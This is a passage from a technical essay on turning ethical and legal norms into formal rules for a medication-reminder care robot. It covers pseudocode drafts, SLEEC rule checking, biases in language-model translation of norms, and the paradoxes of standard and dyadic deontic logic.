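3  IF refusal = yes
4      IF harm = serious
5          RETURN {notify the nurse, disclose only the minimum}
6      ELSE IF consent = given
7          RETURN {wait} or {remind} or {notify the nurse}
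8  ELSE
9      RETURN unrestricted
```

Like the governor with its missing ELSE, the draft is not total, meaning that some inputs get no answer. After the loop, refusal is either yes or no, and the interface allows four values for harm and three for consent, which makes 24 combinations. The draft returns nothing for the six in which the patient has refused, the harm is not known to be serious, and no consent is on record. For example, it returns nothing when a patient without a consent form refuses a drug that is missing from the database.

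The draft may also never terminate. The loop ends only when the patient takes the dose or clearly refuses it. A patient who has fallen asleep or lost consciousness does neither, so the robot repeats its reminder indefinitely and never calls anyone. A time limit would fix this, but it would require adding an input to the module's signature for the number of minutes since the robot offered the dose.

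The order of the tests gives N2 priority over N1, as intended. But the draft checks consent only after a refusal. For a patient who has taken the dose, line 9 returns "unrestricted", so the robot could tell a visitor which medicines the patient takes. N1 and N3 apply to every disclosure, not only to those that follow a refusal. Line 7 also leaves out N3.

Because the module runs repeatedly, the planner could keep switching between tied alternatives in line 7, much as the Bristol robot switched between two people. The designer should require it to keep its choice until an input changes. Line 5 also needs a memory, because it requires another call on every pass while the refusal stands, even after the nurse has answered.

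A reader can find undefined terms in the draft by noting which person or device supplies the meaning of each one. A drug table approved by a pharmacist could define "serious", but nothing defines "the minimum". No program can carry out line 5 until someone replaces that phrase with a list of approved items, such as the room number and the fact of the refusal.

A revised version corrects these faults. If a set specifies no action, the planner may choose any action within the disclosure limit.

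```
1   IF harm = unknown: treat harm as serious
2   IF refusal = unclear
3       IF the robot offered the dose less than 5 minutes ago
4           RETURN {remind the patient, disclose nothing}
5       ELSE: treat refusal as yes
6   IF refusal = yes AND harm = serious AND the nurse has not answered
7       RETURN {notify the nurse, disclose only approved items}
8   IF consent = given
9       RETURN {disclose only approved items}
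10  ELSE
11      RETURN {disclose nothing}
```

This version has no loop, and its final ELSE catches every remaining case, so it always returns an answer. The five minutes are a guess that a clinician would have to replace.

### What the lines mean, separately and together

Line 4 requires the robot to remind the patient and disclose nothing. In a shared ward, a spoken reminder to take a blood thinner reveals something about the patient's health to everyone in earshot. The pseudocode does not define disclosure, so it is unclear whether the robot can obey line 4 there. Shim and Arkin had to make a similar decision about what counts as silence. Their robot treats a patient as withdrawn if the patient's voice stays below a set volume for a set time. Parkinson's disease often weakens the voice, so the rule could fire for a patient who is speaking softly but participating fully in the session.

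Turning pseudocode into a working program does not solve this problem. *Formal Raising* (2026) implements a table of ethical properties in C. Each property has a name, a priority, a flag that marks it as hard, and a function that tests for a violation. A separate function compares two actions. The test for serious harm only reads a true-or-false value named `cause_serious_harm`, which some other part of the system has to work out first.

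A reader can also approve every line and miss what the lines do in combination. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to disclose information without consent only when a patient has refused a dose and the refusal risks serious harm. Lines 6 and 7 seem to guarantee this, but line 1 treats unknown harm as serious, and line 5 treats an unclear response as a refusal after five minutes. As a result, the robot would report a patient who has withheld consent and fallen asleep without taking a vitamin tablet that is missing from the database. A careful reader can find this case by hand in eleven lines. Pseudocode has no rules of inference, so the same reader would have no systematic way to show that a procedure with hundreds of lines contains no such case.

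## Turning written norms into formal rules

Before a machine can check a norm from a law, a hospital policy or a professional code, someone must decide which events trigger it, what response it requires and when another norm overrides it. The most fully developed procedure for this produces SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they come from. Unlike pseudocode, these rules have a precise semantics, so a program can search a whole set of them for faults.

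### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) derives rules for a robot that helps people dress at home. Stakeholders such as users, carers, lawyers and ethicists first list the principles that matter for the robot. They draw on laws, professional codes and cultural sources, and on the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, which include keeping promises and not harming others. They then give each principle a "proxy", something concrete that the robot can detect or do, and link it to one of the robot's capabilities. Assent, for example, is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot detects it through voice recognition. This produces preliminary rules, for example that the robot opens the curtains whenever the user asks.

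Next, the stakeholders look for moral concerns that each preliminary rule raises. Following the curtain rule respects the user's autonomy but exposes a user who is undressed. They therefore add an exception, called a defeater: if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. They then check the longer rule for new concerns. A refusal might badly upset the user, so they add a second defeater that has the robot open the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed.

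Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions is complete, and they advise stopping when another round would not make anyone more confident in the rule. The exceptions a rule includes therefore depend on what the participants happen to think of. Another of their rules has the robot close the curtains before dressing someone, unless the home is on the third floor or above. That exception would not protect the privacy of a user who lives opposite a tower block.

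### When, then, unless, within

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define a fixed grammar for such rules in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They designed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who preferred it to "if-then-else" because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

Each specification first declares the agent's events and measures. An event happens at a particular moment, like a user's request or an alarm. A measure is a value that the agent can look up at any time, like the temperature. A rule then has the form "when *event and condition* then *response* within *time*". The word "unless" adds a defeater, and "otherwise" adds a fallback for a missed deadline. One of their rules is for a firefighting drone:

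```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
  unless personNearby then GoHome
  unless temperature > 35
```

The drone normally sounds an alarm when it starts filming. If somebody is nearby, the noise would be antisocial, so the drone flies home instead. Above 35°C there is probably a fire close by, so the rule requires neither response and the drone can keep filming. In ordinary English, the last "unless" might cancel only the flight home, or the alarm as well. In this language, the last "unless" clause (called a defeater) whose condition is true replaces everything before it, so a temperature above 35°C cancels both. Writers who want a different grouping can use curly brackets.

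Getir Yaman and colleagues translate the rules into tock-CSP so that an existing model checker can test them for conflict and redundancy. Tock-CSP is a notation for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. The checker tests the rules in pairs, so it misses conflicts that take three rules to produce.

### Four kinds of fault

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, check the whole set at once. They define a trace as a sequence of time points, each with its clock time, the events that occur and the value of every measure. Let L(R) be the set of all traces that obey every rule in R. The faults then have exact definitions:

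| Fault | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Nobody has broken a rule yet, but every way of continuing breaks one. | Some trace so far has no continuation in L(R). |
| Redundancy | Removing rule *r* changes nothing. | L(R without *r*) ⊆ L(R) |
| Over-restriction | The rules exclude a behaviour *p* that the system exists to provide. | L(R) ∩ L(*p*) = ∅ |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow a behaviour *c* that people want to prevent. | L(R) ∩ L(*c*) ≠ ∅ |

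The tool translates the rules into a form of first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether any trace satisfies the resulting formula. The solver returns a satisfying trace if there is one. Otherwise it returns a proof that none exists, which the tool uses to highlight the clauses responsible. The last two tests also require someone to write down *p* and *c*.

### The care robot's norms as rules

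Here is a first translation of the care robot's three norms. `SendOtherDetails` stands for sending the nurse anything outside the approved list.

```
N1  when DoseRefused and (not consent)
    then not NotifyNurse within 10 minutes
N2  when DoseRefused and (harm = serious)
    then NotifyNurse within 10 minutes
N3  when NotifyNurse
    then not SendOtherDetails within 10 minutes
```

The translation has already changed N1 from a standing prohibition on disclosing health information into a ten-minute ban on calling the nurse after a refusal. This happened because every rule in this language needs a triggering event, and every prohibition needs a time limit so that it does not disable an event permanently.

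A checker would report the known conflict between N1 and N2, which arises when a patient is in danger and has not consented. N2 then requires a call during the same ten minutes in which N1 forbids one. N2 outranks N1, so the obvious repair is to add "unless (harm = serious)" to N1.

Another conflict remains after this repair. Suppose the patient refuses a blood thinner at 9:00 and a vitamin tablet at 9:01, before the robot has called anyone. N2 requires a call by 9:10. Missing the vitamin is not serious, so the second refusal triggers N1, which forbids any call until 9:11. From 9:01, the robot cannot obey both rules. A human reader could easily miss this conflict because neither refusal causes it alone. Feng and colleagues designed their check to search for such overlapping time windows.

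For a redundancy, suppose that the hospital's lawyer adds a rule from its incident policy:

```
H1  when DoseRefused and (harm = serious)
    then NotifyNurse within 30 minutes
```

Every trace that obeys N2 also obeys H1, so the checker would report H1 as redundant. The lawyer can safely delete H1 if the policy is about the same call. But if the policy requires a written report after the call, the translator has used the wrong event, and deleting H1 would remove a real duty.

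The choice of events also affects which conflicts the checker can find. N1 and N2 clash visibly because both mention `NotifyNurse`. If N1 instead banned an event called `Disclose`, and a fourth rule stated that every call to the nurse is a disclosure, the norms would still conflict, but no rule would block the call directly. Feng and colleagues state that their conflict check, which looks for directly blocked responses, does not cover such conflicts. The over-restriction test would find the problem if someone had listed calling the nurse without consent about a serious refusal as something the robot must be able to do. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses language models to find relations in meaning between a system's capabilities, like the one between `NotifyNurse` and `Disclose`.

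### What the checks found in real projects

Feng and colleagues tested their tool on nine projects, including a care robot, a drone that detects tree diseases, a hospital triage system and a check of data-processing agreements against European privacy law. Eight stakeholders (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers) wrote 233 rules. They reviewed the rules by hand before anyone ran the tool, which took less than a minute per project on a laptop.

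The stakeholders accepted 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency as genuine, a total of 68, although the article's abstract gives 62. They dismissed six other reports, all of insufficiency, as spurious. Each conflict involved just two or three rules, but it arose only for particular values of two or three measures out of 20 to 33, which makes conflicts hard to find by reading the rules.

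Every project had missing rules, the most common fault, so 60% of the repairs added a rule and only 10% deleted one. There were probably more gaps than the tool found, since it can test only for concerns that somebody lists. Because the stakeholders were also co-authors of the article and the study had no comparison group, it is better evidence that the faults exist than that other teams would find the tool easy to use.

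*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives a more troubling example from the care robot. After a fall, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes, but if the user does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would not call for the person who most needs help. The rule also conflicts with a duty to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

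Their revised rule applies the ban only to users who respond when the robot speaks to them, and shortens it to one minute. This removes the conflict with the smoke alarm, but a conscious user's refusal now binds the robot for one minute instead of four. The checker cannot show whether that reduction is acceptable.

Experts without technical training can find a checker's output hard to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to explain each conflict in plain English and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each repaired one set of rules with the model and a different set without it, and had 25 minutes for each set. Both groups resolved all four problems with the model and only two of four without it. This is promising,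 but the study measured only whether the checker still found faults. It did not measure whether the repaired rules still expressed what the experts wanted, so a group could pass by deleting an important norm.

Other work from 2026 extends this approach. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) write human values as explicit goals before deriving rules from them, so that stakeholders can negotiate conflicts early. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) express SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. This could suit conditions such as "highly distressed", though somebody would still have to choose the degrees of truth. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the rules while the system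 is running.

### Translation by language models

Feng and colleagues spent about 140 hours developing and evaluating their nine case studies. Having a language model write the first draft could save time, but one risk is that the model responds to the wording of a norm instead of its content. "Must" and "should" often express duties, but the "should" in "a picnic list should include sandwiches" does not.

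Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, gave six language models 445 everyday sentences that describe no obligation and 445 that do. They asked the models whether each sentence expressed an obligation, with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". Without these words, the models found an obligation in at most 4% of the sentences that describe none. With them, this rose to 54–98%, depending on the model. "Must" had the strongest effect and "have to" the weakest.

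GPT-4o also missed real obligations. It recognised 99% of them when they contained one of the words, but only 6% when they did not. A model like this could turn a hospital's advice into a duty and overlook a duty written as a plain statement, such as "the nurse keeps the file confidential".

Part of the effect may come from the question, because a sentence with "must" grammatically expresses an obligation even if nobody is bound by it. However, the effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence was an obligation, or whether it mandated compliance in all cases. People also responded to the words, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating of everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. Park and colleagues recommend giving the model labelled examples with the reasoning behind each label.

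The choice of target logic also matters. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compared four logics on the same 103 arguments, 47 of them typical of bioethics. Each argument had premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V1 translated all three into formulas, and a theorem prover tried to derive the conclusion. If the proof failed, the language model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times.

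One of the four was ordinary first-order logic, in which a translator has to add principles about duty by hand. The other three already include such principles. The simplest of these, KD, includes the principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so two conflicting duties produce a contradiction. The other two can express conditional duties, including those that arise only after someone has broken another duty.

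GPT-4o with KD did best, with valid proofs for 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%). Both models struggled with first-order logic, although it led to fewer syntax errors than the two conditional logics and worked best for commonsense reasoning. A team should therefore choose a logic that suits its norms before translating them. The exact percentages matter less, since both models date from 2024.

### Provable but wrong

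In Farjami and colleagues' experiment, success means that the prover found a proof, which does not show that the formulas express the original argument. In one of their cases, a feverish and confused patient refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The explanation concludes that the refusal is not an autonomous decision, so "the reason to treat remains". But the prover had to derive the stronger conclusion that one *ought* to treat. When the proof failed, the model added a clearer link between the patient's lack of competence and the obligation. Such a link may be sound ethics, but it is a new moral premise, and the experiment's measure of success favoured any addition that would complete the proof.

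Mistranslation also happens without a language model. In Calinescu and colleagues' article, the original rule about falls imposes a four-minute ban on calls, but the accompanying text describes a three-minute ban. Both versions are well formed and conflict with the smoke-alarm rule, so the checker would report a conflict either way. The article's description of the finished robot also omits the new condition about responsive users. A programmer working from that description would reintroduce the fault that leaves an unconscious person on the floor.

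Back-translation can catch such errors. Somebody who has not seen the original norm turns the formula back into plain language, and the norm's author compares the two. The repaired N1 would come back as "if a patient refuses a dose without having consented to disclosure, do not call the nurse for ten minutes unless the harm is serious". The author would notice that the time limit is new and that the rule no longer stops the robot from discussing the patient's medicines with a visitor. The back-translator should work from the definitions of the symbols, not their names. A checker treats `consent` only as a label, but a person or language model may guess the intended meaning from the name and correct the mistake inadvertently.

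Test cases catch errors that sound reasonable in English. The norm's author describes concrete situations and the right response to each, preferably before seeing the formula. For example, a patient without a consent form refuses a vitamin tablet at 9:00 and a blood thinner at 9:01. A nurse would expect the robot to call at once. The repaired N1 forbids a call until 9:10 and N2 requires one by 9:11, so the robot waits about nine minutes before calling and fails the test. A checker would not report a conflict, because the robot can obey both rules by calling between 9:10 and 9:11.

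Expert review is still necessary, because a trace shows what the rules allow but not whether allowing it is wrong. For instance, Feng and colleagues' stakeholders had to discuss whether it is bad if patients can disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. Reviewers should look at such traces as well as the rules, since Dennis and Fisher's smart home example shows how easily people approve rules without noticing their consequences.

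### When the stakeholders disagree

The law settles some disputes in advance, since a team cannot vote to ignore data protection rules. For the rest, Townsend and colleagues ask the stakeholders to judge which principle matters most in the particular setting and to write the result as a defeater. They do not rank the principles in general. They expect some disagreements to remain however long the group discusses them, and they want the group to record these and agree on a policy for proceeding without a resolution. They argue that an inclusive process makes the outcome legitimate, but they do not specify who makes the final decision.

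Calinescu and colleagues add the option of cancelling the project, which they count as a good outcome if the alternative is an agent that violates people's norms. They acknowledge that the field still needs methods for negotiating priorities and deciding when to stop. Cancelling, however, gives a veto to whoever objects most firmly, and patients who would have benefited from the robot go without it.

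Who takes part also matters. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose the care robot's tasks, but all eight people who wrote rules for Feng and colleagues' study were professionals.

Formal rules can at least narrow a dispute. A nurse and a patients' representative may both accept N1, N2 and the defeater that ranks them, but disagree only about whether a missed antidepressant counts as serious harm. The hospital can then refer that one drug-table entry to its ethics committee and record who approved it and why.

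## Stating duties in standard deontic logic, and where it fails

Feng and colleagues' conflict check can miss a clash between a duty to call the nurse and a ban on disclosure if the rules treat calls and disclosures as separate events. Deontic logic has rules for deriving one duty from another, so it can find such clashes. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken trace the field to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The field's best-known system is standard deontic logic (SDL), which Farjami and colleagues tested under the name KD.

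### Operators, axioms and one rule

SDL adds a single symbol, O, to propositional logic. If *p* is a statement, such as "the robot discloses", then O *p* means "it ought to be that *p*". Permission (P) and prohibition (F) are abbreviations:

P *p* = ¬O¬*p*

F *p* = O¬*p*

An act is permitted if there is no duty to avoid it, and forbidden if there is one. The distinctive principles of SDL are two axioms and a rule:

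- **K.** O(*p* → *q*) → (O *p* → O *q*)
- **D.** O *p* → ¬O¬*p*
- **Necessitation.** If *p* is provable, then O *p* is provable.

By K, if it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and *p* ought to be, then *q* ought to be. By D, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. SDL also includes everything provable in propositional logic and the rule modus ponens, which gives *q* from *p* and *p* → *q*. It does not include O *p* → *p*, because people and robots break their duties.

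Necessitation is easy to misapply. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) stress in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that it applies only to statements that have been proved, not to everything that happens to be true. If a programmer stored "this patient has refused the dose" as an axiom, the rule would produce a duty that the patient refuse it. Facts about the current case must therefore be premises about that case only. The rule also makes every logical truth obligatory, for example that the robot either discloses or does not. These duties are harmless, but they keep the list of provable duties from ever being empty, so a program cannot use an empty list to detect that no norm applies.

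Bringsjord and colleagues propose that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Under this policy, as under Arkin's governor, the care robot would never remind anyone, because its norms include nothing about reminders and SDL can prove neither P *remind* nor F *remind*.

### Truth in ideal worlds

The semantics of SDL uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory from its standpoint holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), last revised in November 2026, gives these conditions, though it calls the worlds "acceptable":

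- O *p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world.
- P *p* is true if *p* holds in at least one ideal world.
- F *p* is true if *p* holds in no ideal world.

Suppose the care robot has told a visitor about a patient's medicine without consent. F *disclose* is still true in the actual world, because the robot keeps quiet in every ideal world.

Every world must have at least one ideal world. This requirement makes axiom D valid, because if *p* and ¬*p* were both obligatory, both would have to be true in some ideal world, which is impossible.

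*Supplement to Deontic Logic* (McNamara, 2010) states that SDL is sound and complete for these models. This means that a formula is provable exactly when it is true at every world in every model, so a single model in which it is false at some world shows that it is not provable.

### A derivation that a machine can check

Let *n* stand for "the robot notifies the nurse" and *d* for "the robot discloses". The specification includes the axiom that whenever the robot notifies the nurse, it discloses.

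```
1  n → d                          axiom of the specification
2  ¬d → ¬n                        from 1, propositional logic
3  O(¬d → ¬n)                     from 2, necessitation
4  O(¬d → ¬n) → (O¬d → O¬n)       axiom K
5  O¬d → O¬n                      from 3 and 4, modus ponens
```

Line 5 means that if disclosing is forbidden, calling the nurse is forbidden too. The same steps work for any provable conditional and give the rule RM: if *p* → *q* is provable, so is O *p* → O *q*.

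*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) shows how to automate such checks in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. It defines each formula as a function that returns true or false for each world, so O *p* becomes "*p* is true at every ideal world". One command then sends a conjecture to automatic provers, and another searches for a countermodel. Isabelle/HOL's higher-order logic has no general decision procedure, but *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) points out that decidable problems in propositional modal logic, the family that includes SDL, stay decidable after this translation.

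RM is safe only if the conditional is provable. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) prints RM as an ordinary formula, (*p* → *q*) → (O *p* → O *q*), which would apply to any conditional that happens to be true. Since *p* → *q* is true whenever *p* is false, a robot programmed with this formula would have every possible duty as soon as it failed to fulfil one.

### When N1 and N2 collide

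The known conflict between N1 and N2, over an endangered patient who has not consented to disclosure, takes three lines in SDL:

```
1  O¬d         N1, no consent
2  O d         N2, serious risk
3  ¬O¬d        from 2, axiom D
```

Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. For example, they imply P *read*, "the robot may read the whole file to a visitor". Line 1 implies "O¬*d* or P *read*", because an "or" statement is true if either part is. Line 3 rules out O¬*d*, which leaves P *read*. The same two steps prove any other statement.

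The effect on the robot depends on how the module uses the logic. A module that approves every act it can prove permitted will approve everything, while one that blocks every act it can prove forbidden will block everything, including waiting. Each verdict has a valid proof in both cases, so the module needs a separate consistency check before acting on any of them.

Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction, but a single pair of opposite duties still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. In the semantics, the patient's situation then has no ideal worlds, so every statement holds trivially in all of them. Nothing is permitted either, because permission requires at least one ideal world, so a robot that needed proof of permission could not act.

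A better response is to distinguish a prima facie duty, which holds unless something outweighs it, from a duty that holds all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that SDL is a logic only of duties all things considered. On that view the designer encoded N1 wrongly, and because N2 outranks it, N1 should forbid disclosure only if there is neither consent nor a serious risk. This removes the contradiction, but the designer has to work out by hand which duty takes priority, since SDL has no symbol for priority. The correction also lifts the ban on telling a visitor in an emergency, because *d* does not specify who receives the information.

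### Gentle murder at the bedside

N3 causes a problem even after this correction. Let *m* stand for "the robot discloses only the minimum". Disclosing the minimum is still disclosing, so *m* → *d* is an axiom. A natural encoding of N3 is *d* → O *m*, which means that if the robot discloses, it ought to disclose only the minimum. Suppose there is no consent and no serious risk, but the robot has disclosed anyway.

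```
1  O¬d         N1
2  d           fact
3  d → O m     N3
4  O m         from 2 and 3
5  O d         from 4, by RM and m → d
6  ¬O¬d        from 5, axiom D
```

Lines 1 and 6 contradict each other, so the module can again prove any statement. The contradiction arises because a norm meant to limit the damage has produced a duty to disclose.

The gentle murder paradox, which James Forrester published in 1984, follows this pattern. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering him, so if Smith murders Jones, it follows that he ought to murder him. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) sets out a version that starts from "it ought to be that if Smith murders Jones, he does so gently" and also needs the principle O(*p* → *q*) → (*p* → O *q*), which SDL does not contain.

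A designer can therefore avoid the contradiction by writing N3 as O(*d* → *m*). But if disclosure is forbidden, the robot discloses in no ideal world, so any conditional beginning "if it discloses" is true in all of them. O(*d* → *m*) then follows from N1 alone, and so does a duty to read out the whole file if the robot discloses. Written this way, N3 gives no guidance once the robot has wrongly disclosed.

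Testing can easily miss the contradiction in the first encoding. After a refusal, risk, consent and disclosure give eight combinations. With the corrected N1, the only inconsistent one is where there is no serious risk, the patient has not consented and the robot has disclosed. A designer who tested only the four combinations of risk and consent would find nothing wrong. The encoding also has a fault that no consistency check can find. When a patient has consented and disclosure is optional, *d* → O *m* still leads to O *d*, so the robot acquires a duty to disclose by disclosing.

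### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm had published a more general problem in 1963. It concerns contrary-to-duty norms, which apply once somebody has broken another norm. In outline, the four sentences are:

1. Jones ought to visit his neighbours to help them.
2. It ought to be that Jones announces his visit if he goes.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to announce a visit.
4. Jones does not go.

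A faithful encoding must be consistent, because the situation is perfectly possible. The sentences must also be independent, meaning that none follows from the others, because each adds information. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones announces a visit", sentence 1 is O *g* and sentence 4 is ¬*g*. Sentences 2 and 3 can each have the O outside the conditional or inside it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto ran all four combinations in Isabelle/HOL, with these results:

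| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | The four sentences are inconsistent. |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1. |
| *g* → O *t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4. |
| *g* → O *t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Sentence 3 follows from 1, and sentence 2 from 4. |

In the inconsistent encoding, O *t* follows from sentences 1 and 2 by K, while sentences 3 and 4 give O¬*t*, and D does not allow both. Sentence 3 becomes redundant if O applies to the whole conditional, because Jones goes in every ideal world, so the condition "if he does not go" is never met there. Sentence 2 becomes redundant if O applies only to the second part of the conditional, because Jones does not in fact go, and a conditional with a false first part is true.

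Redundancy can mislead a designer, though it may look like the lesser fault. A redundancy check like the one for SLEEC rules would flag sentence 3 as redundant. If the designer deleted it, the specification would lose its only norm for the case where Jones stays at home.

The pattern also occurs in real regulation. In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, Benzmüller and Parent (2018) encoded two norms from European data protection law: a company must process personal data lawfully, and it must erase any it has processed unlawfully. They added a contractual duty to keep lawfully processed data, and the fact that some data had been processed unlawfully. In SDL, the automatic provers derived a contradiction. They then proved that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to, and that somebody ought to kill the boss, an unrelated statement included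 to show the danger. In a dyadic logic, which has an operator for conditional duties, the same norms were consistent and only the duty to erase the data remained.

Bringsjord and colleagues retell Chisholm's example with a surgeon who fails to perform a lifesaving operation, and they call such cases an open problem for their own method. Even if robots never break a norm, the humans they work with will, and the robots must then act in a situation their norms were supposed to prevent.

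### Ross's paradox and the filter

By RM, a duty to post a letter entails a duty to post it or burn it, since posting it makes "post or burn" true. Someone who burned the letter could then claim to have fulfilled a duty. This is Ross's paradox, published by Alf Ross in 1941. Likewise, the care robot's duty to notify the nurse entails a duty to notify the nurse or tell a visitor.

One defence is that the weaker statement is true but misleading, because nobody who knew that the letter had to be posted would say only that it must be posted or burned. People can rely on this convention in conversation, but a planner that receives a list of duties from a module won't apply it unless somebody programs it to.

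The paradox does no harm in a filter that requires each proposed action to fulfil every duty. An action that fulfils the original duties also fulfils everything that follows from them, so the derived duties never change the verdict. The filter rejects telling a visitor, for example, because the nurse still has not been called. The paradox matters if a guard accepts any action that fulfils at least one duty on a list. If the list includes derived duties, telling the visitor passes. It also matters if the module gives duties to a planner as goals, because the planner might fulfil "call the nurse or tell a visitor" by doing whichever is easier. In both designs, the module should pass on only the duties that people wrote, not those derived from them.

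### Is careless encoding to blame?

Some philosophers blame such puzzles on bad translation rather than on the logic. Joaquin reports that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong traces the gentle murder paradox to confusion about which part of the sentence O applies to, that others explain it differently, and that there is no consensus.

For N3 the reply is largely right. The norm limits what a disclosure may contain, but *d* → O *m* turns it into a duty to make a limited disclosure. If *x* stands for "the robot discloses more than the minimum", N3 can be written as O¬*x*. This formula creates no duty to disclose after a wrongful disclosure, so the contradiction disappears. The new N3 is redundant when N1 forbids all disclosure, but it still limits what the robot may disclose when the patient has consented. It also distinguishes a robot that wrongly gave a visitor the minimum, and so broke one norm, from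 a robot that read out the whole file and broke two.

Joaquin argues that O should apply to commands, not to descriptions of actions, and he rejects RM for descriptions. His counterexample is a conditional about someone cleaning a dirty room. SDL's version of RM covers only provable conditionals, and this one is not provable, so it does not refute the rule. Giving up RM would also undo the earlier derivation that a ban on disclosure covers calls to the nurse.

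Changing the encoding doesn't solve the problem for norms that require a new action after a violation. Suppose the hospital requires a robot that has wrongly disclosed to report this to the patient, and forbids a robot that has not disclosed from reporting a disclosure. With *a* for "the robot reports a disclosure to the patient", the norms and the fact are O¬*d*, O(¬*d* → ¬*a*), *d* → O *a* and *d*. These have the same form as Chisholm's sentences in the inconsistent encoding. Moving the O in either conditional removes the inconsistency but makes that conditional redundant, because it then follows from another of the sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is almost universally accepted that SDL cannot faithfully represent a conditional duty of this kind.

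If the hospital drops the ban on false reports, the contradiction goes away, but SDL still derives O(¬*d* ∧ *a*) from O¬*d* and O *a*. This is a duty to keep the information private and also report having disclosed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "pragmatic oddity". A consistency check cannot detect it, because the formula is consistent.

### Where the logic remains useful

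SDL is most reliable during design, for duties that hold all things considered and in situations where nobody has yet broken a norm. In those cases, the designer can use it to prove that a prohibition on one action also covers another, as with calls to the nurse. A contradiction means either that the norms conflict or that somebody has encoded them badly, and the designer should resolve it before the robot runs.

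If the model finder returns a model, the norms are consistent with the stated facts, and there is at least one ideal world in which the robot fulfils all its duties. The robot may still be unable to fulfil them, for example because the nurse's phone is switched off. SDL also does not represent who acts or when, so O *n* is true whether the robot ought to call within ten minutes or within a week.

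The designer should run the consistency check for every combination of facts, including those in which the robot or a person has already broken a norm. This is feasible for a small propositional specification such as the care robot's, which has eight combinations. When a combination is inconsistent and the designer cannot repair the encoding, the module should return "none permitted" instead of a proof, so that the robot asks the nurse to come to the room. A human still needs to review any case that passes the check after a violation, and would notice a duty to report a disclosure that ought never to have happened.

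## Choosing a logic for exceptions, agency and time

Standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot express what a robot should do after breaking a norm, which of two norms outranks the other, who has to act, or how long a duty lasts. Logicians have developed extensions for each of these problems, but each extension has its own gaps, so a designer has to choose based on what the norms contain. The care robot's norms raise all four problems.

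### Duties that apply after a violation

Dyadic deontic logic replaces O *p* with O(*p* | *q*), which means *p* is obligatory given *q*. Its semantics ranks worlds from better to worse instead of sorting them into ideal and non-ideal ones. Benzmüller and colleagues use Lennart Åqvist's system E as their main example of a dyadic logic. In system E, O(*p* | *q*) is true if *p* holds in all the best worlds where *q* holds. The unconditional O *p* is the special case in which *q* is always true.

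Suppose a patient has not consented to disclosure and there is no serious risk. The care robot's norms then rank three kinds of world, with the best first:

1. The robot discloses nothing.
2. The robot discloses only the minimum.
3. The robot reads out the whole file.

As before, *d* stands for "the robot discloses" and *m* for "the robot discloses only the minimum". N1 becomes O¬*d*, which is true because the robot discloses nothing in the best worlds. N3 becomes O(*m* | *d*), which is true because in the best worlds where the robot discloses, it discloses only the minimum. O*d* is false, so the gentle murder contradiction does not arise. O(¬*m* | *d*) is also false, so N3 still guides the robot after a wrongful disclosure, unlike O(*d* → *m*).

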